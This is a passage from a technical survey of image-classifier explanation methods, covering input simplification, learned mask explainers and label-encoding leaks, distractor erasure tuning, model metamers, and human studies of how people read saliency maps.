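Glow is invertible, so every image corresponds to exactly one list of internal numbers, its latent code. Schirrmeister and colleagues search over these codes instead of adjusting pixels directly, which discourages the strange patterns that an unrestricted search over pixels tends to find. They also apply the loss to images at random points between the original's code and the simplified image's code, because otherwise the search sometimes failed to recover relevant information. The loss therefore applies mostly to intermediate images that still contain part of the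 original. It doesn't guarantee that the final simplified image gets the same prediction, so this needs to be checked separately.

### Six edited photographs and a comparison with saliency maps

The evidence for the post-hoc version comes from CIFAR-10 pictures that the network misclassified. Schirrmeister and colleagues simplified each picture, looked for a possible cause of the error in the result, and edited the original to remove it. In the six examples they highlight, the edits removed black dots, the top of a tree, high-frequency texture, a circle and, in two cases, colour. Each edit corrected the network's prediction.

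This is a sensible way to use an explanation, because the simplified image suggests a hypothesis that is then tested on the original photograph with the unaltered network. For these six pictures, the test is fairly good evidence that the edited feature contributed to the error, even if one doubts the simplified image.

It is much weaker evidence for the method. The researchers chose the pictures, and they don't report how many hypotheses failed. A misclassified picture is often close to the boundary between two classes, where many edits could change the answer, including edits to parts that the simplified image didn't emphasise. Removing all the colour is also a large change. A stronger test would use a random sample of errors, make edits of similar size elsewhere in each picture, and compare the success rates. It would also include people who saw only the original photograph, since someone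 might suspect the treetop without seeing the simplified image.

Schirrmeister and colleagues visually compare their simplified images with saliency maps from prediction difference analysis and from expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and conclude that SimpleBits reveals more information. A simplified image can show things that a heatmap can't, such as a particular colour or a texture that has been smoothed away. But their conclusion rests on how informative the pictures look, and they report no deletion score or other measure of faithfulness for either kind of explanation. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the edits or a quantitative test of the post-hoc method.

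### Related compressors and image generators

The methods most similar to SimpleBits mostly aim to save storage. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, compress images so that only information useful for prediction remains. They assume that certain changes, such as a small rotation, never affect any label of interest, and discard whatever distinguishes an image from its altered versions. On ImageNet, the compressed images take less than a thousandth of the bits JPEG needs, and classification accuracy doesn't fall. Much of the saving comes from storing an abstract code instead of a picture, which leaves less for a person to look at. The choice of changes determines what counts as irrelevant, whereas SimpleBits learns this from the labels or the network.

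Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression*, also penalise bits in a condensed dataset. They minimise the sum of its code length and a weighted training loss, the same form as the SimpleBits objective. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier distillation method had used an information-theoretic measure of storage. SimpleBits, however, had added a generative model's code length to condensation three years earlier. The measures differ in that SimpleBits counts the bits that a fixed generative model would assign to the finished images, while Bao and colleagues learn compact codes and small decoders for the images and count the bits needed to store them.

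Their results confirm that condensed images are highly redundant. They report up to 170 times more compression than standard distillation at similar accuracy. On one ten-class subset of ImageNet, with at most 192 kilobytes per class, networks trained on their images reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the standard method they build on and 87.4% for the full dataset. They don't address whether people can learn anything about a network from the compressed images.

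Some explanation methods generate images without trying to make them simple. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) train a decoder to rebuild the input from the activations of one layer of a classifier. They compare the result with the output of an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and rebuild images. If the autoencoder's version shows a texture that the classifier's version lacks, the layer has probably discarded that texture. The comparison separates what the classifier lost from what any decoder would have blurred. In their user study, people without expertise could identify concepts that were relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. However, a layer can retain information that later layers ignore, so a detail in the rebuilt image may have had no effect on the classifier's answer.

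More recent generative methods often change an image's meaning instead of reducing its bits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image model to study attributes such as colour, pattern and texture. Learned explainers that do simplify images have partly returned to masks. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), for example, trains a small autoencoder to mark the regions a classifier needs. A mask cannot smooth or recolour an image, but anyone can check which original pixels it keeps.

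## Trained explainers and models adapted to erased distractors

Searching for a mask one picture at a time is slow because each search starts from scratch. Instead, a network called an explainer can be trained once, on a whole dataset, to take a picture and output a mask for it. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, L2X. LIME and KernelSHAP run the classifier thousands of times to explain one picture, while L2X needs a single forward pass through the explainer. On 10,000 artificial inputs, L2X was faster than both, even with its training time included.

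L2X trains two networks together. The selector sees the whole picture *x* and produces a mask *m*(*x*) that keeps *k* pixels or patches, where the user chooses *k*. The predictor *g* sees only the kept part, with zeros everywhere else, and tries to match the class probabilities that the original classifier *f* gives for the whole picture. Training maximises

E[Σ<sub>c</sub> *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) · log *g*<sub>c</sub>(*m*(*x*) ⊙ *x*)]

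Apart from a constant, this is meant as a lower bound on the mutual information between the kept pixels and the classifier's answer. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses a similar pair of networks but lets the number of kept features vary from input to input, with a penalty for each feature kept.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. L2X kept 4 of 49 patches, and the classifier gave those patches on a black background the same label as the whole digit 95.8% of the time. Because this test used the original classifier, its result is much stronger evidence about that classifier than accuracy figures from the predictor.

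### When the mask gives away the answer

The predictor learns from the selector's masks, so the masks themselves can come to encode the class. Suppose the selector can already tell camels from cows, and it keeps only the top-left pixel of every camel picture and only the top-right pixel of every cow picture. The predictor can then learn to identify the animal from the pixel's position, even though both pixels show only sky.

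| Picture | Top-left pixel | Top-right pixel | What the selector keeps | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camel | 200 | 190 | 200, on the left | camel |
| Second camel | 120 | 130 | 120, on the left | camel |
| First cow | 200 | 190 | 190, on the right | cow |
| Second cow | 120 | 130 | 130, on the right | cow |

The predictor is always right, but only because it can infer the label from the pixel's position. The corners are equally bright in camel and cow pictures, so their values carry no information about the label. Perfect accuracy on the masked pictures shows that the selector can classify, but not which pixels the original classifier needs.

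Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call this encoding. They prove that encoding is the best solution to the training problem when the picture determines the label, the objective penalises the number of kept pixels, and there are at least as many pixels as classes. The optimal selector then keeps at most one pixel per picture. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so choosing one pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

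EVAL-X, a separate evaluator used to detect encoding, is trained on pictures in which each pixel is hidden with probability one half. These random masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, where REAL-X is the explainer introduced with EVAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same masks |
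|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always answering "1" would score about the same as L2X's 11.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X, because the researchers used the smallest *k* that kept the predictor's accuracy within 5% of a full classifier's, which favours encoding. Such small masks are also unlike EVAL-X's training pictures, nearly all of which show between 350 and 434 pixels. But the brightness of a single pixel cannot identify ten digits with 96% accuracy, so L2X was clearly encoding.

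Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let *x*<sub>v</sub> be the values of the pixels in a set *v*, and let *E*<sub>v</sub> = 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. An explanation encodes if, for some of the selections it makes,

P(*y* | *x*<sub>v</sub>, *E*<sub>v</sub> = 1) ≠ P(*y* | *x*<sub>v</sub>)

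In the example, the probability of "camel" is ½ given the brightness of the top-left pixel, but 1 given that the selector chose this pixel.

The definition also covers a subtler kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues built composite pictures with a coloured patch and two animal photographs, one above the other. If the patch is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. A selector that keeps only the relevant animal shows real evidence, but it hides the colour that made that animal relevant. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of dying. An explanation that shows only the heart scan leaves out the blood test.

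### Remedies and their costs

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, like EVAL-X, and then trains the selector to do well with that predictor. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code from them. A drawback is that REAL-X selects more irrelevant features. On artificial data, they made up 3 to 11% of its selections, compared with 1 to 3% for INVASE. The table also shows a seven-point gap between REAL-X's own predictor and EVAL-X, even though both were trained in the same way. The selector had probably learned to exploit quirks of its particular predictor. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X first among four methods on almost all of 50 chest X-rays, but their ranking measures whether the selections look sufficient to a doctor.

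Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can still encode. When it could keep only one of the four patches in the composite pictures, it always kept the relevant animal and never the colour. The size limit partly explains this, because no single patch could have shown both. EVAL-X, whose score is the average log-probability of the correct label (−0.69 for guessing), didn't detect the problem either.

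| What the explanation keeps | EVAL-X score (higher is better) | STRIPE-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Relevant animal only | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the lower animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position gives away the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, but it prefers the relevant animal alone to an explanation that always keeps the lower animal and so cannot encode anything. STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' remedy, subtracts a penalty for whatever the selection reveals beyond the values:

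STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − *α* · E[*I*(*E*<sub>v</sub>; *y* | *x*<sub>v</sub>)]

They set *α* to 20. For the code with the two corners, the selection reveals the whole label, which amounts to 0.69 in the same units, so the score falls from −0.69 to about −14.6. An explanation that always kept the top-left corner would still score −0.69. The method needs another learned model to estimate the penalty, and the factor of 20 magnifies that model's errors.

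Retraining a classifier on the masked pictures, as ROAR does, does not help. ROAR gave the relevant animal alone the same score as the complete explanation, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) lists the leak that Rong and colleagues found as one of ROAR's drawbacks. Even an evaluator trained on random masks is reliable only if nobody optimises explanations against it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used such an evaluator to construct explanations of film reviews that encoded the predictions and still passed the EVAL-X test.

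A more basic problem is that a surrogate trained to imitate a classifier can learn associations that the classifier doesn't use. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate for the original model, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) similarly treats L2X as fitting a new model to labels from a fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier looks only at the animal, but 95% of the camels stand on sand. A surrogate that sees only sand can then predict the answer "camel" quite well, so a mask of bare sand could earn a good score without any encoding. Puli and colleagues let the user choose whether *y* is the true label or the classifier's answer, but sand is correlated with both.

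### Distractor erasure tuning

Bhalla and colleagues avoid the selector and optimise a mask for each picture. Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), changes the classifier so that masked pictures no longer confuse it. The explanation is the smallest mask that nearly preserves the class probabilities:

*m*(*x*) = argmin<sub>m</sub> |*m*| such that E<sub>q∼Q</sub> ‖*f*(*m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *q*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *ε*

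Here |*m*| is the number of kept pixels, and *Q* is the distribution of fillings. In the experiments, each filling is one uniform colour close to the dataset's average.

If a network reacts badly to this colour, covering a harmless piece of wall changes its output, and the mask has to keep the wall. One could look for a filling that suits the network, but that would mean searching over every possible distribution of images, and there may be no suitable one. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fix the filling and adapt the network. They begin with a copy *f*<sub>v</sub> of the original network *f*<sub>b</sub> and with masks that keep everything. If *x*<sub>s</sub> is the simplified picture, they repeat three steps:

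1. With the network fixed, shrink the masks by minimising |*m*| + *λ*<sub>1</sub>‖*f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>)‖.
2. Round the mask values to 0 or 1, keeping fewer pixels each time.
3. With the masks fixed, train the network by minimising ‖*f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>)‖ + *λ*<sub>2</sub>‖*f*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>v</sub>(*x*)‖.

Suppose the original network gives the label "camel" a probability of 95% for a picture of a camel in front of a wall, but only 70% when part of the wall is grey. The first step would tend to keep that part. If the rounding drops it anyway, the third step might bring the probability back to 94%, and later masks could then leave out more of the wall. The last term keeps the network's outputs for whole pictures close to the original's.

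### The theorem and its conditions

Bhalla and colleagues state a theorem that these masks recover the signal, in the mask-based sense defined earlier, under three conditions:

- The network is Bayes optimal, which means that it gives the true label probabilities for every picture that can occur.
- The filling suits the network, so that no other filling would give smaller masks on average.
- The signal isn't redundant. The smallest mask that preserves the label probabilities must leave nothing informative outside it.

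The first condition excludes the networks that most need explaining. For example, a network that relies on sand alone isn't optimal if the animal is also informative. The last condition rules out the two-humped camel, because a mask that keeps only one hump leaves out the other, which is also informative. The random control by Carter and colleagues showed that photographs in general are highly redundant.

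The proof also seems to have a gap. It first fills the masked area with distractors from other pictures and assumes that the resulting picture could occur. This can fail if the object stands in a different place, or if the same light falls on object and background. For any other filling, the proof concludes that the masks must be the same because both sets are the sparsest. But a network that is optimal on photographs can behave in any way on inputs that never occur. Given a grey canvas with one odd pixel, it could answer "camel" if the pixel is in the top-left corner and "cow" if it is in the top right. Its smallest masks would then keep at most one pixel of sky.

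So the theorem doesn't rule out encoding, and DiET, like L2X, adapts the masks and the network to each other. DiET's coarse masks and gradual changes to an existing network probably make a code harder to develop. Experiments with known pixels are needed to show whether one develops in practice.

### Overlap with the true pixels

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two datasets of this kind with ResNet-18 classifiers. In Hard MNIST, the digit to be classified appears somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. For the second dataset, they added a small, barely visible noise patch to every chest X-ray labelled "normal" and to none labelled "pneumonia". When they put the patch on the pneumonia X-rays instead in the test set, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it clearly relied on the patch.

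Each map's score measures how well its top-ranked pixels match an equal number of true pixels. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. FullGrad, the strongest ordinary attribution method here, combines gradients with respect to the input and the network's bias terms.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
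| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

Because the two sets are equally large, a score of 0.461 corresponds to roughly 63% of DiET's top-ranked pixels being on the digit, compared with 56% for FullGrad. On the X-rays, the figures are about 90% and 69%. B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to be interpretable, scored 0.465 on Hard MNIST, so DiET had no advantage there. The B-cos networks did not train successfully on the X-rays.

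Masks that only encoded the network's prediction could have fallen anywhere in the image, so the X-ray result is good evidence that DiET wasn't mainly encoding. DiET also held up fairly well against manipulation. When Bhalla and colleagues trained networks whose gradients point to an arbitrary corner of the picture, DiET's overlap on the X-rays fell to 0.631, while FullGrad's fell to 0.004.

The evidence from photographs of faces is weaker, because nobody knows which pixels truly determine the label. The task was to classify hair as dark, blonde or grey. The adapted network was 96% accurate when the 80% of pixels that DiET ranked lowest were masked, and 34% accurate, about the same as guessing, when the 80% it ranked highest were masked. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the pixels outside the masks contain no information about the label. But they tested only the adapted network, which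 had learned to do without those pixels. A new network trained on them might still be able to predict the label.

### A different network with the same answers

The main objection to DiET is that it explains the adapted network, not the one the user asked about. Bhalla and colleagues measured how often the two networks agree. On whole pictures, the adapted network gave the same answer as the original 99.6% of the time for Hard MNIST, 100% for the X-rays and 99.5% for the faces. On simplified pictures, the figures were 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%.

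Two networks can agree this often for different reasons. Suppose both answer "camel" when an image scores above 4 points. The original network gives 3 points for a camel's outline and 3 for sand, while the adapted network gives 6 for sand and none for the outline. Both then answer "camel" when shown a camel on sand.

| Picture | Original network | Adapted network |
|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 6, camel | 6, camel |
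| Cow on grass | 0, cow | 0, cow |
| Camel in a grassy zoo | 3, cow | 0, cow |
| Cow in a desert | 3, cow | 6, camel |

The two models disagree only about cows in deserts. If these make up 0.4% of the test pictures, the models agree on 99.6% of them, the same rate as on Hard MNIST. The original model needs both the animal and the sand, but the explanation would show only sand.

DiET's objective even encourages this kind of change. A mask with only sand is smaller than one with sand and a camel, and the training step teaches the network to classify images from what the mask keeps. The theorem's condition about redundant signals excludes such cases, but they can still occur in real datasets. High agreement on simplified pictures is weak evidence against such a change, because the training optimizes for that agreement directly.

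The adapted network starts as a copy of the original, and its outputs on whole pictures must stay close to the original's, so a wholesale change of strategy seems unlikely. For the X-rays, the reversed test had independently shown that the original relied on the noise patch, and DiET found that patch. Bhalla and colleagues also tried DiET's rankings on the original networks, where they generally did better than gradient-based rankings in removal tests. This is the most relevant evidence, though removal tests have the usual problems with masked pictures.

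These replies make DiET a reasonable source of hypotheses about the original network. To test one, a user could run both networks on pictures that separate the suspected features, such as cows in deserts. The user could also deploy the adapted network, so that the explanation at least concerns the network that makes the decisions. DiET needs full access to the network and suitable training pictures, although on Hard MNIST 1,500 unlabelled pictures worked nearly as well as the full training set. With 90% of the pixels masked, accuracy was 96.2% after tuning on the smaller set and 97.7% after tuning on the full one.

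### Networks that output their own sufficient subsets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, build the explanation into the classifier. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with one fixed filling, and that guaranteeing a set close to the smallest size is also NP-hard. Their alternative, sufficient subset training, gives the network a second output with a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pixels that score at least 0.5 form the explanation *S*. During training, the network processes each picture twice, first whole and then with the pixels outside *S* altered, and minimises

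classification error + *λ* · (error in reproducing its first answer from the altered picture) + *ξ* · (sum of the pixel scores)

The altered pixels can take fixed values, random values, or the most damaging values within a small range. The last version aims for robust sufficiency, which means the network's prediction must stay the same under any change of up to 0.12 in the other pixels. The table compares it with three searches on ordinary networks: Carter and colleagues' SIS, the LIME inventors' Anchors, and Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search.

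| Method (ImageNet) | Part of the picture kept | Sets that pass the robustness test | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |

The speed is impressive, but the small sets need careful interpretation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.12 leaves most of a picture visible, so the network still receives far more information than the 0.46% in the explanation. If no such change could alter a network's prediction, the empty set would be sufficient. The comparison also involves different networks, because only the new one was trained to pass the test.

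The network kept its answer 99.1% of the time when given only 0.65% of a handwritten digit, about five pixels, with random values for the other pixels. The same network chooses the pixels and classifies the image from them, so their positions could also easily encode part of the answer. A test with an evaluator not trained on these masks would help settle whether they do.

The explanation concerns the network in use, so the main objection to DiET does not apply. But it is no longer post-hoc, and it still shows only sufficiency. Training takes about twice as much computation. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and about 2% on CIFAR-10, but rose slightly on handwritten digits.

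### Learned rankings for a frozen classifier

Two methods from 2026 train only the explainer and leave the classifier unchanged. Singh and colleagues attach a small network to the classifier's internal features. It outputs a coarse heatmap, which they multiply with the picture, and they feed the product back into the same classifier. They train the small network to make the classifier accurate on these masked pictures. There is no second network that could learn to read a code in the heatmap, although the classifier may still respond oddly to darkened pictures. The training objective approximates their own measure of explanation quality, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

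Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion tests. They object that methods such as DiET assume a nearly binary division into signal and noise, and learn a ranking instead. A ranking changes in jumps, which gives gradients nothing to follow, so they replace it with a soft version. They compare each region's score *a*<sub>i</sub> with evenly spaced target scores *p*<sub>j</sub>, one for each rank, and calculate

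exp(−(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>j</sub>)² / *τ*)

They then rescale the table until every row and column sums to 1. For two regions with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, targets of 1 and 0.5, and *τ* = 0.1, the first region gets 82% of the top rank and the second gets 18%. Removing the "top region" then means fading the first by 82% and the second by 18%. Small changes in the scores change the result smoothly. During training, the method also adds random noise to try out different orders.

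During training, the explainer ranks whole blocks of pixels on grids of varying size and position, so that it cannot easily exploit the classifier's reactions to individual pixels. The table gives results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred fillings. TIS, the strongest competing method, scores many incomplete sets of patches.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Time per picture |
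|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.25 s |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 s |
| Learned ranking | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 s |
| Learned ranking, three extra training steps on each picture | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.55 s |

The single-pass version is about 70 times as fast as TIS, slightly better on deletion and worse on insertion. It was trained on these two tests, so its scores on them mostly show that the training generalises to new pictures. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that both tests are imperfect proxies and report that the method also does well on ROAD and on outlining objects.

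The sharp outlines are hard to interpret because some of the sharpness may come from DINOv3, the large vision model the explainer is built on. DINOv3 already represents objects in detail, and only the part of the explainer on top of it learns from the classifier. Training the same explainer on a classifier with random weights would give an idea of how much DINOv3 contributes.

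## From a simplified input to the basis of a decision

Suppose someone simplifies a photograph of a dog until only an ear is left. The network still answers "dog", so they conclude that it recognised the dog in the photograph by its ear. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The network gives the simplified image the same output as the original.
2. It reaches this output by the same internal route.
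3. It did not use what the simplification removed.
4. It did use what remains.
5. The person reads the remainder correctly.

Running the network on the simplified image checks only the first premise. The others need separate evidence, and each is false for some networks and images.

### What counts as the same output

"The same output" can mean the same label, the same probability or the same raw scores. Keeping the same label is a weak test, since the reduced washbasin photograph kept its label with hardly any confidence. The probability can also stay the same when the raw scores change a lot. A photograph that scores 10 for "camel" and 5 for "cow" gets the same 99.3% probability for "camel" as a simplified image that scores 1 and −4. Most of the evidence for a camel has gone, and the probability is unchanged only because the cow score fell by the same amount.

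The output also has to come from the original network, because a second network trained alongside the masks may learn to predict the answer from the masks' positions, as L2X's predictor did.

What replaces the removed patches matters here too. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. With the other patches black, ten or fewer were enough for about 80% of the photographs. With the other patches blurred instead, small groups were enough for more photographs.

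If simplifying an image changes the network's output, the simplified image cannot explain the original decision. If the output stays the same, the remaining parts of the image are enough to produce it when the removed parts are filled in that particular way. This limited conclusion holds despite all the objections that follow.

### Whether the network takes the same route

A simplified image can match the original's score for different reasons. The repainted camel picture, which had slightly duller sand and a black sky, matched the photograph's score even though the black sky contributed nothing to it.

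Model metamers are a much more extreme case. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical because the eye responds to them in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They chose a photograph *x* and a layer *k*, started from an image *x*′ of random noise, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

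‖*φ*<sub>k</sub>(*x*′) − *φ*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)‖ / ‖*φ*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)‖

where *φ*<sub>k</sub> stands for the activations of layer *k*. If these match, the activations of all later layers match too, and so does the answer, because the later layers receive nothing else. The layers before *k* can respond quite differently. The researchers kept an image only if its activations matched far better than those of two random photographs would, and if the network put it in the same class as the original.

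Twenty-two people then sorted metamers from five standard ImageNet networks into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. For the last layers, people did little better than chance (about 6%), and many of the images looked like noise. The networks recognised these images as well as they recognised the photographs. Networks trained on larger datasets or without labels gave similar results. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, so these metamers seem to depend on properties specific to that network.

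An image can therefore match a photograph's late activations and receive the same classification without containing a recognisable trace of the object. Many simplification methods apply a weaker test, because they compare only the outputs.

The repainted camel picture looks fairly ordinary, but the network still processes it differently from the original. So it isn't enough to reply that nobody simplifies an image by starting from noise. Masks keep original pixels and bit penalties discourage noise, but this only makes a simplified image less likely to look like a metamer.

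A better reply is to match the network's activations as well as its answer. Suhail and colleagues compare activations at five layers of a ResNet-18. A close match is good evidence that the network reaches its answer in the same way for both images, but requiring one limits how much the method can remove. Early layers discard little information, so their metamers (images that produce the same activations as a photograph) look like the original. An image that matches a photograph from the first layers onwards will therefore hardly be simpler than the photograph.

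Changing the network through adversarial training also helps. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers easier to recognise, though late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs.

If the simplified image and the photograph produce matching activations from some layer onwards, we can say that the network processes them alike from that layer. If they match only in their outputs, the simplified image shows one way the network can reach that output, but it may have processed the photograph differently.

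### Whether the network used what was removed

A hypothetical network answers "dog" when it finds an ear or a snout. The reading *e* is 1 if an ear is visible and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the same reading for the snout.

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Ear and snout | 1 |
| Ear only | 1 |
| Snout only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Suppose the photograph shows both, and the ear takes 300 bits to encode and the snout 500. The simplest image that preserves the score then contains only the ear. Whether the network used the snout depends on how it calculates the score. It could compute

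min(*e* + *s*, 1)

in which case the ear and the snout contribute equally to the sum. Or it could compute

*e* + (1 − *e*) · *s*

in which case a visible ear multiplies the snout reading by zero. The two formulas give the same score for all four pictures, so a method that looks only at scores will produce the same simplified image for both networks. It would be reasonable to say that the second network didn't use the snout, but wrong to say so of the first.

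Removing only the ear from the photograph leaves the score at 1. So if a part is unused whenever removing it makes no difference, the network didn't use the ear either, and the simplified image consists entirely of something the network didn't use.

A method that matches activations can distinguish the two networks. In the first, the sum before the ceiling is 2 for the photograph and 1 for the ear alone, so a method that preserves this sum has to keep the snout. In the second, the product (1 − *e*) · *s* is zero for both inputs, so a method that preserves this product can remove the snout.

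Real networks often have alternatives like these, though it isn't clear exactly how often. Shitole and colleagues searched for several sufficient groups of patches in each photograph and describe the network's decisions as a list of alternatives, each requiring several patches together. They report an average of 1.87 groups per photograph with no patches in common. But in their breakdown, 79% of photographs have only one such group, which would put the average at about 1.2. Even on the lower figure, nearly a fifth of the photographs have at least two separate regions that are each enough for the network's decision.

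A single simplified image supports only the claim that the network doesn't need the removed parts as long as the remaining ones are there, so the natural remedy is to show several simplified images.

### Whether the network used what remains

Distractors cause the opposite problem. In the second example from Haufe and colleagues, where *x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* − *x*<sub>2</sub>, the best model adds the two features to recover the label *y*. Suppose the label is either 1 or −1, and take an input with *y* = 1 and the distractor *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3, so *x*<sub>1</sub> = −2.

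| Input | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Distractor set to zero | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Only the distractor kept | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Repainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repainted another way | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A mask that sets features to zero must keep both features, including the distractor, to preserve the output of 1. If the mask only needs to preserve the sign of the output, and with it the label, the smallest sufficient part is the distractor alone, which carries no information about the label.

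The premise is literally true, because the model does use *x*<sub>2</sub> in its calculation, but it fails if it means that the remaining parts are the model's evidence for the label. Haufe and colleagues point out that if the two features were independent, a model with the same weights would instead be adding up two separate pieces of evidence. Neither the model nor the simplified input is enough to tell which of these is happening, because that depends on how the features vary together in the data.

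A method that can repaint the image does not avoid the problem. It can remove the distractor by producing the input (1, 0), but this changes *x*<sub>1</sub> from its original value of −2 to 1. The input (0, 1) is just as simple, and there the output appears to come entirely from the distractor. The model gives the same output for both inputs, so the choice between them comes from the simplifier.

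The same thing happens with real images. When Feather and colleagues added a roughness penalty to their search, people recognised more of the metamers of a standard AlexNet. The network was the same, so the improvement came from the penalty. They had left such penalties out of their main experiments because the penalties can hide how far a network's responses diverge from human perception.

Suhail and colleagues varied the weights in their objective for pictures of dogs. With heavy penalties on area and roughness, the mask kept only a tiny patch. With lighter penalties it kept much of the dog and some background, and with penalties lighter still, the whole dog. One mask also included a leash, which they interpret as a learned shortcut. That is plausible, but a different setting might have left the leash out without any change to the network.

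Repeating the simplification with different penalties and generators can reduce this problem, because a feature that remains in every version is less likely to be an artifact of one method. But repetition doesn't remove a true distractor that the model relies on. If deleting a remaining part from the simplified image changes the output, the output for that image depends on the part, but this test doesn't show whether the part is evidence for the class or cancels something else.

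### Whether people read the result correctly

A faithful explanation can still mislead the person looking at it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this as part of 19 studies with 50 participants each. BagNet, one of the networks used, scores small regions of a picture for every class, adds up each class's scores, and picks the class with the largest total. Its heatmaps display those scores, so the most strongly coloured map belongs to the network's answer. Participants saw the maps for four bird species and were asked which one the network had chosen. They were right 50.4% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 30.0% when it hadn't, compared with 25% for guessing.

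The maps contained the answer, so the errors came from how people read them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to grade vague qualities on fine scales, but choosing the reddest of four maps doesn't involve such grading.

People also tend to believe the network's predictions. In another of the studies, participants saw one prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the study had no comparison group without maps, so it is hard to tell how much the maps added to a general willingness to trust the network.

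Asking people to predict the network's answers tests their understanding of it better than asking whether they find an explanation convincing. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can predict a model's answers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), for example, counts an answer as right only if it matches the network's, so someone who correctly identifies a bird is marked wrong if the network misidentified it.

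Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a large study of this kind with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, usually with heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps, so the maps could not help by simply revealing the answer. A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, made without the network. Each participant did one of three tasks: telling huskies from wolves for a network that relied on the background, telling apart two families of leaves, or telling kit foxes from red foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives their accuracy in the last session.

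| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Made without the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. A method's deletion score was a poor predictor of whether it helped people.

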